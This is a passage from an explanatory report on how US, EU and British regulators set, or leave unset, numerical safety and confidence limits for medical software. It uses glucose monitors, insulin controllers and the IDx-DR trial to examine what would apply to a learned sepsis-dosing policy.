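The bans on two errors and the cap on wrong directions apply to the study's observed results, with no allowance for chance. In the G7 15 Day study, none of the readings below 70 had a blood value above 180, but the error could still happen. If 130 wearers have no such error, up to about 2.3% of similar wearers could still have one in a study of the same length (upper 95% bound).

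A ban on any observed error also makes larger studies riskier for the manufacturer. Suppose a monitor has an independent 1-in-5,000 chance of making a forbidden error on each low reading. It has an 82% chance of passing a study with 1,000 low readings, but only a 14% chance with 10,000. The ban can still make sense for an error that should have a traceable cause, since a single case is a reason to investigate.

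Meeting the 1% cap on wrong directions depends on very few events. The G7 15 Day study recorded 218 pairs in which blood glucose was falling by more than 2 mg/dL a minute. In two of them (0.9%), the monitor showed a rise of more than 1 mg/dL a minute. A third error would have raised the rate to 1.4%. The upper 95% bound on the error rate is about 2.9% even if the readings are independent, so the study met the cap without showing that the true rate is below 1%.

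The rule's wording is also somewhat unclear about what the 1% is a percentage of. The sensible reading is 1% of fast falls. If it meant 1% of all 19,750 pairs in the direction test, a monitor could show a rise during 90% of the fast falls and still pass, because fast falls are so rare. The choice of denominator made a similar difference to the AI Clinician's hazard rates.

### No number for insulin doses

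An automated insulin controller is much closer to a learned treatment policy because it calculates a dose from glucose readings and commands a pump to deliver it. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) contains the rule for these devices, 21 CFR 862.1356, which dates from FDA's decision on Tandem's Control-IQ in December 2019. FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) for a Medtronic algorithm that responds to predicted low glucose shows that the rule is still in use.

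The rule sets no numerical limit on dosing behaviour, such as a maximum rate of excessive doses or a cap on time with low glucose, and it specifies no required confidence level. Instead, the manufacturer must provide clinical data that demonstrate "appropriate, as determined by FDA, clinical performance". The rule uses the phrase "appropriate, as determined by FDA" ten times, for requirements ranging from clinical data to user training.

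Several other requirements resemble parts of a safety or trust margin. The controller must keep therapy safe when it loses contact with the sensor or pump, and it must store a record of its commands, alarms and malfunctions. FDA can require data collection after release to look for rare harms. The label must report how often severe low glucose and other serious events occurred in the clinical study, but the rule sets no maximum rate for them.

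The main numerical protection is the accuracy required of the controller's glucose readings. Unless FDA accepts an alternative, the controller may take readings only from monitors cleared under 862.1355, which must meet set accuracy limits. Those limits do not cover how the controller uses the readings, so it could receive perfect readings and still give too much insulin.

FDA could have set a numerical limit on the share of time that glucose is below 70 mg/dL. Monitors record glucose every five minutes, so a study can measure this, and the insulin experiment in the previous section placed a limit on a similar measure. But glucose also depends on meals, exercise and how quickly the body absorbs insulin, so the same controller could stay within a limit in one group and exceed it in another. Case-by-case review allows FDA to take this into account, but neither patients nor competing developers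 can tell from the rule what performance is good enough.

### Goals for an autonomous eye test

For some devices, the numerical limits are set for a particular trial instead of in the regulation. IDx-DR is software that checks retinal photographs for diabetic damage and decides, without a doctor reading them, whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the software on people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. After the trial, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

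After discussions with FDA, the researchers agreed on two goals, one for *sensitivity* (the share of patients with the disease whom the software detects) and one for *specificity* (the share of patients without it whom the software clears). They locked the software before the trial began, and an outside company kept the developer from accessing the software or the results until the data were final.

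| Measure | Goal | Level the trial had to rule out | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) |

Both results were above the goals, but the statistical tests used the lower numbers in the third column. The confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so the trial showed that sensitivity was above 75% but not that it was above 85%. If the goals had worked like the limits for glucose monitors, IDx-DR would have failed on sensitivity and passed on specificity.

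Sample size was a practical reason for the gap between the goals and the tests. The software detected the disease in 173 of the 198 patients who had it. At that rate, the trial would have needed more than 500 patients with the disease to put a one-sided 95% lower bound on sensitivity above 85%. Abràmoff and colleagues write that the goals reflected expected enrolment as well as regulatory requirements. A reader who sees only the 85% sensitivity goal could easily think the trial guaranteed more than it did.

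The trial also shows how deferral affects reported sensitivity. The software could not produce a result for 33 of the 852 patients with a reference diagnosis because their images were too poor, and ten of those 33 had the disease. The main analysis excluded all 33. Counting the ten as missed cases would lower the observed sensitivity from 87.4% to 83.2%. The lower figure would be too harsh if clinics follow the instructions to retest or refer any patient who gets no result, but the higher figure depends on clinics doing so.

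The regulation that followed, 21 CFR 886.1100, requires manufacturers to report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals but sets no minimum for either, according to the text reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. Unlike the rule for glucose monitors, it also addresses repeated measurements, and an analysis may not treat several samples from one patient as independent without adequate justification. For AEYE-DS, a later eye-screening system under the same regulation, Innolitics lists different goals of sensitivity above 82% and specificity above 87%. That system could miss slightly more disease but had to send fewer healthy patients to a specialist.

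### What sepsis dosing lacks

Regulators could set these numbers because they could check whether an output was right. For a glucose monitor, a laboratory analyser provides the correct value. For IDx-DR, three trained readers graded wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes and decided by majority vote. A sepsis dose has no equivalent reference. A learned policy is supposed to improve on clinicians' doses, so a dose that differs from the clinician's may be a mistake or an improvement. Doses given to survivors are also an unreliable reference, since some patients survive despite their treatment.

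Feedback was also quick. A blood sample taken at the same time shows whether a glucose reading was wrong. In the eye trial, a specialist photographer took the reference images during the same visit, so the trial did not have to wait for vision loss from diabetes, which can take years. Sepsis dosing gives some quick feedback, because clinicians can soon see whether a vasopressor is raising blood pressure. But survival is known only later, and it reflects every treatment the patient received, not just one dose.

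The third condition was an agreed link between error and harm. The insulin calculator in the previous section shows this link. Its correction dose aims to bring glucose down to 108 mg/dL. If true glucose is 180 and the monitor reads 15% too high, the calculator corrects for an extra 27 mg/dL, and glucose ends up at about 81, which is still safe. If the monitor reads 40% too high, glucose ends up at about 36, which is an emergency. Real patients are less predictable, but this difference in harm is why a regulator would tolerate many 15% errors and almost no 40% errors. In eye screening, a missed case can delay treatment that would save a patient's sight, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment.

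Even the most obvious errors in sepsis treatment are open to dispute, since doctors may have good reasons to leave very low blood pressure almost untreated. A regulator would have to define these exceptions before forbidding that choice.

A hospital cannot assume that the limits for glucose monitors hold in intensive care. FDA's summary for the G7 15 Day warns against using it in critically ill patients because nobody has evaluated its performance in them.

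Parts of a sepsis system could still meet limits of this kind. If the software predicts a patient's lactate or blood pressure four hours ahead, the hospital can later compare the prediction with the measured value. A regulator could require, for example, that the lower bound on the share of accurate predictions exceed 85% for patients in shock, with each patient counted as one unit. Passing would show that the software can forecast patients' course under the treatments they received, but not that the dose it recommended was right.

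## What do the rules for clinical decision software require?

Glucose monitors, insulin controllers and eye-screening software are all medical devices, so the FDA can attach requirements to them. Software that advises clinicians may not be a device, because a 2016 US law excludes decision software from the device rules if it meets four criteria, one of which concerns how easily a clinician can check the software's reasoning. European and British law make no such exception. None of the three jurisdictions sets a numerical limit on the harm that a sepsis-dosing policy may cause.

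### The four criteria

FDA's current reading of the law is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. Guidance does not bind anyone, but it tells developers which products FDA intends to regulate. Decision software is not a device if it meets all of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
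2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software.

The first two criteria concern the software's inputs, the third its output, and the fourth the user's ability to check that output.

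### What changed from 2022

FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, described the 2026 revision as cutting unnecessary regulation. The law firm Covington found that it made some helpful clarifications but did not fundamentally change the agency's approach. The table compares the revision with the previous version on the points that matter most for a treatment policy.

| Topic | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
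|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Fails criterion 3, so software has to offer a list of options | Still fails criterion 3, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score for a disease | Fails criterion 3 | FDA deleted this statement and gives examples of risk scores that it will leave alone |
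| Urgent decision | Fails criterion 3 | Fails criterion 4, and in many of FDA's examples criterion 3 as well |
| Automation bias | Part of criterion 3 | Part of criterion 4 |

Lawyers disagree about what the change means for software that gives only one recommendation. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* treats such software as potentially outside the device definition. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that it still fails criterion 3 and that FDA is only choosing not to regulate it. The text of the guidance supports their reading. The difference matters to developers because FDA could start regulating this software without any change in the law.

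One of FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. But Covington notes that FDA does not explain how a developer should establish that only one option is clinically appropriate.

FDA mostly changed where the rule on urgent decisions appears. The 6 January version still mentioned urgency once under criterion 3, which the National Law Review described as a possible oversight, and FDA deleted that mention on 29 January. Neither version defines an urgent decision. The closest thing to a numerical threshold is an example in which FDA would not regulate software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, but would regulate the same software if it predicted events in the next 24 hours.

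Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions. It can lead a clinician to follow bad advice or miss a problem the software didn't flag. FDA argues that urgency makes it worse because the clinician has less time to consider other information. The agency moved this concern to criterion 4, where it still counts against highly automated software, although Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes FDA as walking it back. Cooley objects, more persuasively, that FDA supports the point with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. That is weak support for a rule about hospitals, though it doesn't show that clinicians are immune to the bias.

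### A sepsis policy against each criterion

Consider a policy like the AI Clinician, which recommends a single combination of fluid and vasopressor every four hours.

Under Criterion 1, FDA treats a single test result as medical information and repeated measurements as a pattern, but accepts that there is a continuum between them. Software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluids meets the criterion. Software that analyses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration does not, nor does software that uses repeated troponin tests over 24 hours to estimate the size of a heart attack.

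A four-hourly sepsis policy falls between the daily and hourly examples. It would probably fail, because it usually considers the patient's history as well as the latest reading, like the troponin software, and because much of the blood pressure data in intensive care comes from continuous monitoring. A policy with shorter intervals would be even more likely to fail, so a developer who shortens the interval for clinical reasons could also affect the software's legal status.

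**Criterion 2.** Blood pressure, lactate and other routine results count as medical information because accepted sources support their relevance to sepsis. But FDA usually considers software that analyses a pattern to fail this criterion too. In the heart disease example, FDA would also regulate the software if it used genetic variants with no established relevance to the prediction. Adding an experimental blood marker to sepsis software might have the same result, even if the marker made the predictions more accurate.

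The policy fails **Criterion 3** because a recommendation of one dose is a specific treatment output. The exception for cases with only one appropriate option is unlikely to apply, because doctors still disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors.

FDA does, however, accept a prioritised list of treatment options, provided that the software isn't intended to replace or direct the clinician's judgement. The developer would therefore have a much better chance of passing by showing the three combinations with the highest estimated returns. If clinicians nearly always chose the first, the effect on patients would be almost the same as showing that one alone.

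The recommendation must also go to a health care professional. FDA lists a mealtime insulin calculator for patients as a device, and an insulin pump that sets the dose itself fits the exemption even less.

A learned policy for vasopressor dosing most clearly fails **Criterion 4**, which requires that a clinician be able to independently review the basis of a recommendation. FDA does not accept that a clinician can do this when the decision is critical and time-sensitive. Its examples of devices include software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician, and choosing a vasopressor dose for a patient in shock is at least as urgent.

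Even for software that isn't used in urgent decisions, FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the inputs, how the algorithm was developed, the patients in its data and the validation results. Clinicians should also be able to see how the software's logic applied to their patient. In one example, FDA rejects a breast-screening tool trained on 100,000 cases, partly because its users cannot tell which variables influenced the recommendation. The same criticism would apply to a sepsis policy that selects a dose because its estimated return is 83, compared with 81 for the next best.

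### Does an uncertainty score help?

An uncertainty score could help with part of criterion 4. FDA recommends that software show clinicians the relevant "knowns/unknowns" about a patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected data. In one example, software for patients with chronic lung disease uses their daily step counts and shows the clinician how many days of data are missing and whether the counts vary widely. A warning that a sepsis recommendation is based on few similar patients serves the same purpose.

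FDA expects users to understand the information independently, so the form of the warning matters. "Three similar patients in the records received this dose" would give clinicians something to weigh, whereas "Epistemic variance: 100" would mean nothing to most of them. The developer would still have to explain what counts as similar.

The uncertainty score does little to help meet the other criteria. It doesn't affect the first two because it is not an input. The policy still recommends a specific dose, and high uncertainty would make it harder to argue that only one option is clinically appropriate. The score also can't give the clinician more time.

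A score for aleatoric uncertainty might create a new problem, because it can work as a prediction about the patient. FDA would regulate software that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and guide immediate escalation of care, but not software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant for use in planning before the operation. Using the score to decide which patients to watch closely, as Festor and colleagues suggested, is much closer to the regulated example.

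A developer might also add a trust margin, so that the software shows no dose when epistemic uncertainty is high. A busy clinician could take the blank screen to mean that the patient needs no change in treatment, which is the second kind of automation bias. The software should therefore display a notice that it has withheld a recommendation, with the reason. FDA's guidance supports this kind of disclosure but doesn't set a level of uncertainty at which software must withhold a recommendation.

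### Outside the device definition

A developer could redesign the policy to meet all four criteria. The new version might run once a day for stable patients, use only the latest routine results, offer several options for fluids and explain the basis for each. This is close to the FDA's example of software that should not be a device.

If the software qualifies, FDA doesn't review it before sale or require it to meet any performance threshold. FDA does recommend that the developer describe its validation results, so that clinicians can judge how well the software might work for their patients. In principle, a developer could report that one suggestion in ten was hazardous and still satisfy criterion 4, as long as clinicians could understand the report and the basis for each suggestion.

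The law's exclusion does not cover software that meets the criteria for the highest-risk class of device. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can also end the exclusion for a software function that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, after giving notice and allowing time for comments. "Reasonably likely" sets no numerical threshold. A hospital could also use the software for months before anyone gathered enough evidence to start this process.

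FDA also does not intend to enforce its requirements, including premarket review, for some software that is legally a device. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that FDA has sometimes been too strict with low-risk software, but they warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

The exemption is reasonable to the extent that clinicians with time and information can catch many errors. The criteria are meant to identify software for which this protection is strong, but they are based on the software's inputs, timing and format, not on how often its recommendations are wrong or how many errors clinicians catch. Of two products with the same 5% rate of hazardous suggestions, one could be exempt and the other not, because the first offers a daily list and the second an hourly dose. For some developers, redesigning the screen to qualify for the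 exemption will cost less than running a trial.

A hospital can fill the gap itself by writing a five-part safety margin into the purchase contract for any decision software, including the test the developer has to pass and the conditions for switching the software off. FDA's classification doesn't prevent this, though a small hospital may lack the statisticians and bargaining power to do it.

If the original four-hourly policy counted as a device, FDA would at least review it. No preset limit would apply, so FDA would have to judge the evidence case by case, as it does with insulin controllers.

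### One guidance withdrawn, others planned

The day after it revised its guidance on decision software, FDA withdrew an older document, *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD): Clinical Evaluation*. Sheppard Mullin dates the withdrawal to 7 January 2026. McCarty (2026), in *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD*, writes that the withdrawal seems to fit the recent relaxation of rules for digital health products.

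FDA had issued the document in December 2017, using a text from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. It divided the evidence for medical software into three questions: whether there is a valid scientific link between the software's output and the patient's condition, whether the software processes its inputs correctly, and whether the output achieves its purpose in the intended patients, which is the hardest of the three to answer for a sepsis policy.

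The document's withdrawal left developers without FDA's general account of what their clinical evidence should cover, but it did not remove a numerical limit, because the document contained none. The text is still available, and the decision software guidance of 29 January 2026 still refers readers to the forum's version.

More specific guidance may follow. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027 include final guidance on AI-enabled devices, covering marketing submissions and management over the product's life. The year before, according to MedTech Dive, FDA planned to finish this guidance only if resources allowed. FDA published the draft in January 2025. It also plans draft guidance on generative AI. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the agency considers accepting more uncertainty before release, according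 to Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). FDA took comments on its priorities until 30 November.

The clinical decision software guidance contains little about AI, which it mentions among the methods a developer might describe. Covington notes that the FDA does not directly address AI-generated prescription renewals, which Doctronic provides in Utah.

### European device law

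Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software intended to inform treatment decisions about individual patients is a device, even if a clinician can check its reasoning. Its class depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do. The default is class IIa, but software is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A sepsis-dosing policy would almost certainly be in class III. Before selling it, the manufacturer would need a certificate from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that checks devices against the regulation.

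The manufacturer must identify the hazards, reduce the risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for all of them together. A good overall rate is therefore not enough. The manufacturer must also plan its clinical evaluation, including the measures it will use to decide whether the benefits justify the risks.

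The regulation therefore pushes manufacturers to set a safety margin but does not specify the limit or the confidence level. For untreated low blood pressure, one manufacturer might choose a limit of 2% at 95% confidence, while another might choose 10% and point out that clinicians' own recorded rate was far higher. The notified body would have to decide whether either justification was convincing.

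### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets further requirements for *high-risk* AI. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, so a class III sepsis policy would be included. Four of the Act's articles directly concern safety and trust margins.

| Article | What the manufacturer must do | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|---|
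| 9, risk management | Keep the remaining risk at an acceptable level, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance | The value of each threshold and the confidence required |
| 13, disclosure | State the expected accuracy, what could reduce it and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups | Any minimum accuracy |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override it and stop it | When the system must hand a case to a person |
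| 15, accuracy | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life and declare it in the instructions | What level is appropriate |

Article 9 comes closest to requiring a safety margin. It calls for testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, so a manufacturer could not set a threshold after testing to fit its policy's results. But a probabilistic threshold need not include a confidence level, so a manufacturer could still apply it to the observed rate alone.

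Articles 13 and 14 similarly support a trust margin, because clinicians must be able to interpret the output and disregard it, and an uncertainty score could help with both. The articles don't require such a score or a cut-off for it. FDA considers automation bias when deciding whether software is a device, whereas Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems with it in mind.

### Which European duties apply now?

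None of these four articles applies to medical devices yet. The original AI Act would have applied them from 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, moved the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review includes medical devices among those products and reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Stand-alone systems for purposes such as employment and credit assessment have an earlier date, 2 December 2027.

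Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. These standards are supposed to turn phrases such as "appropriate accuracy" into requirements that a manufacturer can test, and a system that conforms to them is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the European Commission asked for the standards in 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission extended the deadline to August, but the standards bodies missed that too. In October 2026 they published a standard on quality management, while the rest were still in development.

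For now, a manufacturer of a sepsis policy must comply with the Medical Device Regulation in full. Some general parts of the AI Act also apply. Manufacturers and hospitals must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the European Union clarified in the 2026 amendment that they need not guarantee a particular level of understanding.

Two further provisions could reduce what the AI Act adds in 2028. The first allows the Commission to limit specific duties, including those in Articles 9 to 15, where device law already gives equivalent or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties and systems this covers. The risk management duties are an obvious candidate, because both laws require an acceptable level of remaining risk. But if the Commission treated all of Article 9 as a duplicate, manufacturers might no longer have to set probabilistic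 thresholds before testing. There is a good argument for keeping the threshold requirement, because the amendment forbids any limitation that lowers the Act's overall level of protection.

The second provision is a grace period for systems already on the market. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a system before the new rules apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A sepsis policy first sold in July 2028 could therefore be exempt from Articles 9, 13, 14 and 15 for years, although device law would still apply. The grace period also gives manufacturers a reason not to improve an old policy, because if retraining it on data from newer patients counted as a significant change, the improved version would have to meet the full requirements.

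### The British position

Great Britain regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which were based on the EU directives that preceded the 2017 regulation. Software that advises on an individual patient's treatment can be a device under these rules too. Its risks must be acceptable when weighed against its benefits, but the rules set no numerical limit. They classify software less strictly than the 2017 regulation does, and many stand-alone programs fall into class I, the lowest class, in which manufacturers certify their own products.

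The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has said it intends to move some AI products into higher risk classes. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in health care. Until new regulations take effect, a learned sepsis treatment policy could face an independent assessment in the EU but, depending on its classification, none in Great Britain.

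In 2024, the MHRA also started the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with developers on products that are hard to assess under the existing rules. Topics in the pilot included how to explain an AI system's output, handle false statements from language models, and monitor products after release. One product answered clinicians' questions using national treatment guidelines. The Airlock is for testing methods of gathering evidence, and taking part does not amount to approval. A performance level that suited one product there would not bind the manufacturer of another. Other developers would have no reason to follow a limit on uncertainty until it appeared in regulations, or at least in guidance.

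### The five parts compared

The first section divided a testable safety margin into five parts. The table shows who supplies each of them for a sepsis-dosing policy.

| Part | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Not required for non-device software; FDA and the manufacturer settle it for a device | Manufacturer identifies the hazards | Manufacturer identifies the hazards |
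| Limit | None for non-device software; FDA judges each device | Manufacturer chooses, and from August 2028 must do so before testing | Manufacturer chooses |
| Confidence level | Not fixed, though FDA can ask for one when it reviews a device | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| Patients and period | Manufacturer names the patients; no fixed period | Manufacturer names the patients; from August 2028, accuracy must hold throughout the system's life | Manufacturer names the patients; no fixed period |
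| Consequence of a breach | FDA can act against an unsafe device, but no set error rate triggers action | Authorities can restrict or withdraw a device, but no set error rate triggers action | The MHRA can restrict or withdraw a device, but no set error rate triggers action |

The missing confidence level would be the easiest gap to fill. A regulator could require 95% confidence for every limit, much as FDA does for the accuracy of glucose monitors, without deciding which harms matter or how many are tolerable. Manufacturers would still choose the limits, but a few cases that happened to go well would no longer be enough to meet them.

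Setting the limit is harder, because any value has to allow for clinical exceptions and for how sick the patients are. European law requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, but the manufacturer, which profits from the sale, makes the first judgement of what is acceptable. The notified body can reject that judgement but has no official figure for sepsis dosing to compare it with. Two manufacturers could therefore choose very different limits for the same hazard and both obtain a certificate.

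## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Suppose two manufacturers both get the result in the earlier Hoeffding example, so each can show at 95% confidence that its sepsis policy's true rate of harm is below about 5.9%. If one has chosen a limit of 10% and the other a limit of 2%, the first policy passes and the second fails on the same evidence. A statistical test can determine whether a policy meets its limit, but whether a 10% rate of harm is tolerable depends on how bad the harm is, what patients gain in return and who bears the risk.

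The confidence level is also partly a value judgement. Anyone who thinks releasing a bad policy is far worse than delaying a good one could ask for 99% confidence, which would raise the bound on the same cases to 6.8%.

### From harm and benefit to a threshold

Medicine has had a method for turning such judgements into numbers since the 1970s. Pauker and Kassirer, two American physicians, calculated a *therapeutic threshold* for patients who may or may not have a disease. Treatment is the better choice when the probability of disease is above this threshold.

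Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. If so, treatment brings a benefit B compared with no treatment. If not, it does harm H. The expected benefit is pB and the expected harm is (1 − p)H, so the doctor should treat when:

> pB > (1 − p)H, which is the same as p > H/(H + B)

If treatment does 1 unit of harm to a patient without the disease and 9 units of good to a patient with it, the threshold for treating is 1/10, or 10%. A patient with a 15% chance of disease should get the treatment, because the expected benefit is 1.35 and the expected harm is 0.85. If someone judges the side effects to be three times as bad, the threshold rises to 3/12, or 25%, and the same patient should go untreated, although the evidence about the disease has not changed.

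Only the ratio of harm to benefit matters, so a doctor can set the threshold by asking how many unnecessary treatments they would accept to give one necessary treatment. An answer of nine gives a threshold of 10%. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of a further test, which creates two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats above the upper one and tests in between.

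Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, apply the formula to a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is cancerous. They score each outcome by the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill, which is 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a detected one and 5 for an unnecessary operation. The benefit of detection is therefore 80 (95 − 15), and the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%.

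A developer who minimised wrong classifications in their data would have chosen a threshold of 31%. At 31%, the model missed 12% of cancers, compared with 2% at the lower threshold. Among 1,000 women with the study's cancer rate of 41%, that means about 41 more missed cancers and 140 fewer unnecessary operations. Choosing 31% this way treats a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary operation, even though the threshold looks objective because it comes from the data.

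The same formula can set a trust margin. Let q be the probability that a recommended dose is hazardous, L the harm from showing a hazardous dose and C the loss from withholding a sound one. The software should show the dose when:

> q < C/(C + L)

If giving a hazardous dose does nine times as much harm as withholding a sound one (L = 9, C = 1), the system should withhold any dose with a 10% or higher chance of being hazardous. At night, with no specialist in the unit, withholding a sound dose might do three times as much harm (C = 3), and the threshold would rise to 25%. Hospitals can't yet apply this rule to the sepsis policies described earlier, because those policies' uncertainty scores are not calibrated probabilities that a dose is hazardous.

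### Criteria that manufacturers write themselves

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices (ISO, 2019). It treats risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The standard requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. It also allows the criteria for a device's overall risk to differ from those for individual risks.

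According to van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, a company's senior management defines a policy for setting the criteria for acceptable risk, and the plan for each device then states those criteria. The policy has to take account of regulations, technical standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of patients and others. Van Vroonhoven, who worked at Philips and led the group responsible for the standard, describes the process from a manufacturer's side.

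Many companies use a chart with the probability of harm on one axis and its severity on the other. They mark each cell as negligible, in need of further reduction or unacceptable. Van Vroonhoven stresses that such a chart is not enough by itself. One reason for caution is that companies can count probability per use, per hour or per device, which affects how large a risk appears. If a sepsis policy makes 20 recommendations per patient, a fatal error in 1 of every 10,000 recommendations means about 1 death per 500 patients.

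Companies can satisfy the requirement to have criteria for acceptable risk with widely different policies. Johner Institute, a consultancy, gives the example of a rule that no device may carry a risk of catastrophic harm such as death, and notes that this could keep some products off the market. A learned policy for dosing vasopressors could never meet that rule, since a wrong dose can kill. Another company could accept a small risk of death in exchange for a larger reduction in deaths from untreated shock, which is a more sensible rule for sepsis.

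### How FDA weighs benefit against risk

FDA recognises ISO 14971 and examines manufacturers' decisions about acceptable risk when it reviews a device. FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) lists what reviewers should consider for high-risk devices and new types of lower-risk device: the size, probability and duration of the benefits and harms, the uncertainty about each, the available alternatives and the views of patients. The guidance has no formula for combining these factors, and FDA warns that their weights can change as new treatments arrive.

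Two past FDA decisions show how much the alternatives matter. FDA approved a device for a rare, rapidly fatal cancer after a trial suggested, with some uncertainty, that it worked about as well as standard treatment. The device also had less severe side effects. FDA rejected an implanted heart monitor that saved patients about three days in hospital, because implanting it took two days and similar devices needed no such procedure.

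The FDA defines an unreasonable risk as one that "no set of reasonable patients would be willing to endure" for the probable benefit. A device could therefore be acceptable even if most patients would refuse it, as long as some would reasonably choose it. This standard makes sense for an implant that patients can decline. It offers much less protection to a patient in septic shock, who has no say in which software the hospital uses.

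Patient-preference studies measure the trade-offs people would accept. For example, researchers could ask people with diabetes to choose between two insulin pumps, one of which keeps glucose in range for two more hours a day but causes one more severe low each year. The researchers can vary these numbers until people find the two pumps equally attractive, and so estimate the ratio of harm to benefit for the threshold formula. FDA's *Patient Preference Information (PPI) in Medical Device Decision Making* lists diabetes among the fields in which agency scientists have collaborated on such studies.

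FDA (2026) announced new final guidance on patient preference studies on 30 March. The studies remain optional, as Akin Gump's *FDA Presses Forward on Incorporating Patient Preferences in Device Decision Making* points out, so a manufacturer can seek approval without asking any patients about their preferences. For sepsis, researchers would have to ask survivors, relatives or people at risk. Survivors are the easiest to find, but surveying only them would miss the views of patients who died.

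### Four possible benchmarks

A limit on harm can be a fixed rate or depend on how well someone else performs the same task. FDA raised the second option in an August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes the agency as suggesting that devices be compared with either a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". According to FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is not guidance and proposes no policy. The paper could be relevant to a sepsis system built on a language model, but the AI Clinician is not generative AI.

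| Benchmark | What the policy has to show | Main weakness for sepsis dosing |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute harm rate | Hazardous choices stay below a fixed rate, such as 2% | Ignores how sick the patients are and any good reasons for exceptions |
| Current care | It does no more harm than existing practice | Accepts poor results wherever existing practice is poor |
| Median clinician | It does at least as well as the clinician in the middle of the ranking | Half of clinicians may do better |
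| Expert consensus | Its choices match those of a panel | Counts every departure from the panel as an error, even an improvement |

The choice of benchmark can determine whether a policy counts as acceptable. For example, if five doctors treat equal numbers of similar patients and make hazardous choices at rates of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 35%, their median rate is 4%, but the doctor at 35% raises the average to 10%. A policy with a rate of 6% would be better than current care as a whole, but worse than the median doctor and at three times an absolute limit of 2%.

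FDA also asks whether to compare devices with generalists or specialists. If the two best doctors in the example are specialists and the other three are generalists, the specialist median is 1.5% and the generalist median is 8%. The policy with a rate of 6% would then pass only against the generalists. A hospital with specialists always on duty could reasonably reject software that would improve care elsewhere.

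Another choice is whether to test the software alone or with its user. DHInsights reports that the FDA would let this depend on the intended use. When a policy advises clinicians, the fairest comparison is between clinicians who use it and similar clinicians who don't.

Expert consensus is a weak guide to the balance between fluids and vasopressors, because experts disagree about it and the views they share don't reliably predict outcomes. A panel would be more useful for defining clear hazards, as clinical experts did for the AI Clinician. Current care is a poor benchmark for hazards that are already common, such as untreated low blood pressure. It is more useful for mortality, because the acceptable rate depends on how sick the patients are. A sepsis policy could therefore be required to stay within absolute limits on specific hazards and to keep mortality no higher than under current care.

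### How much worse is still "as good"?

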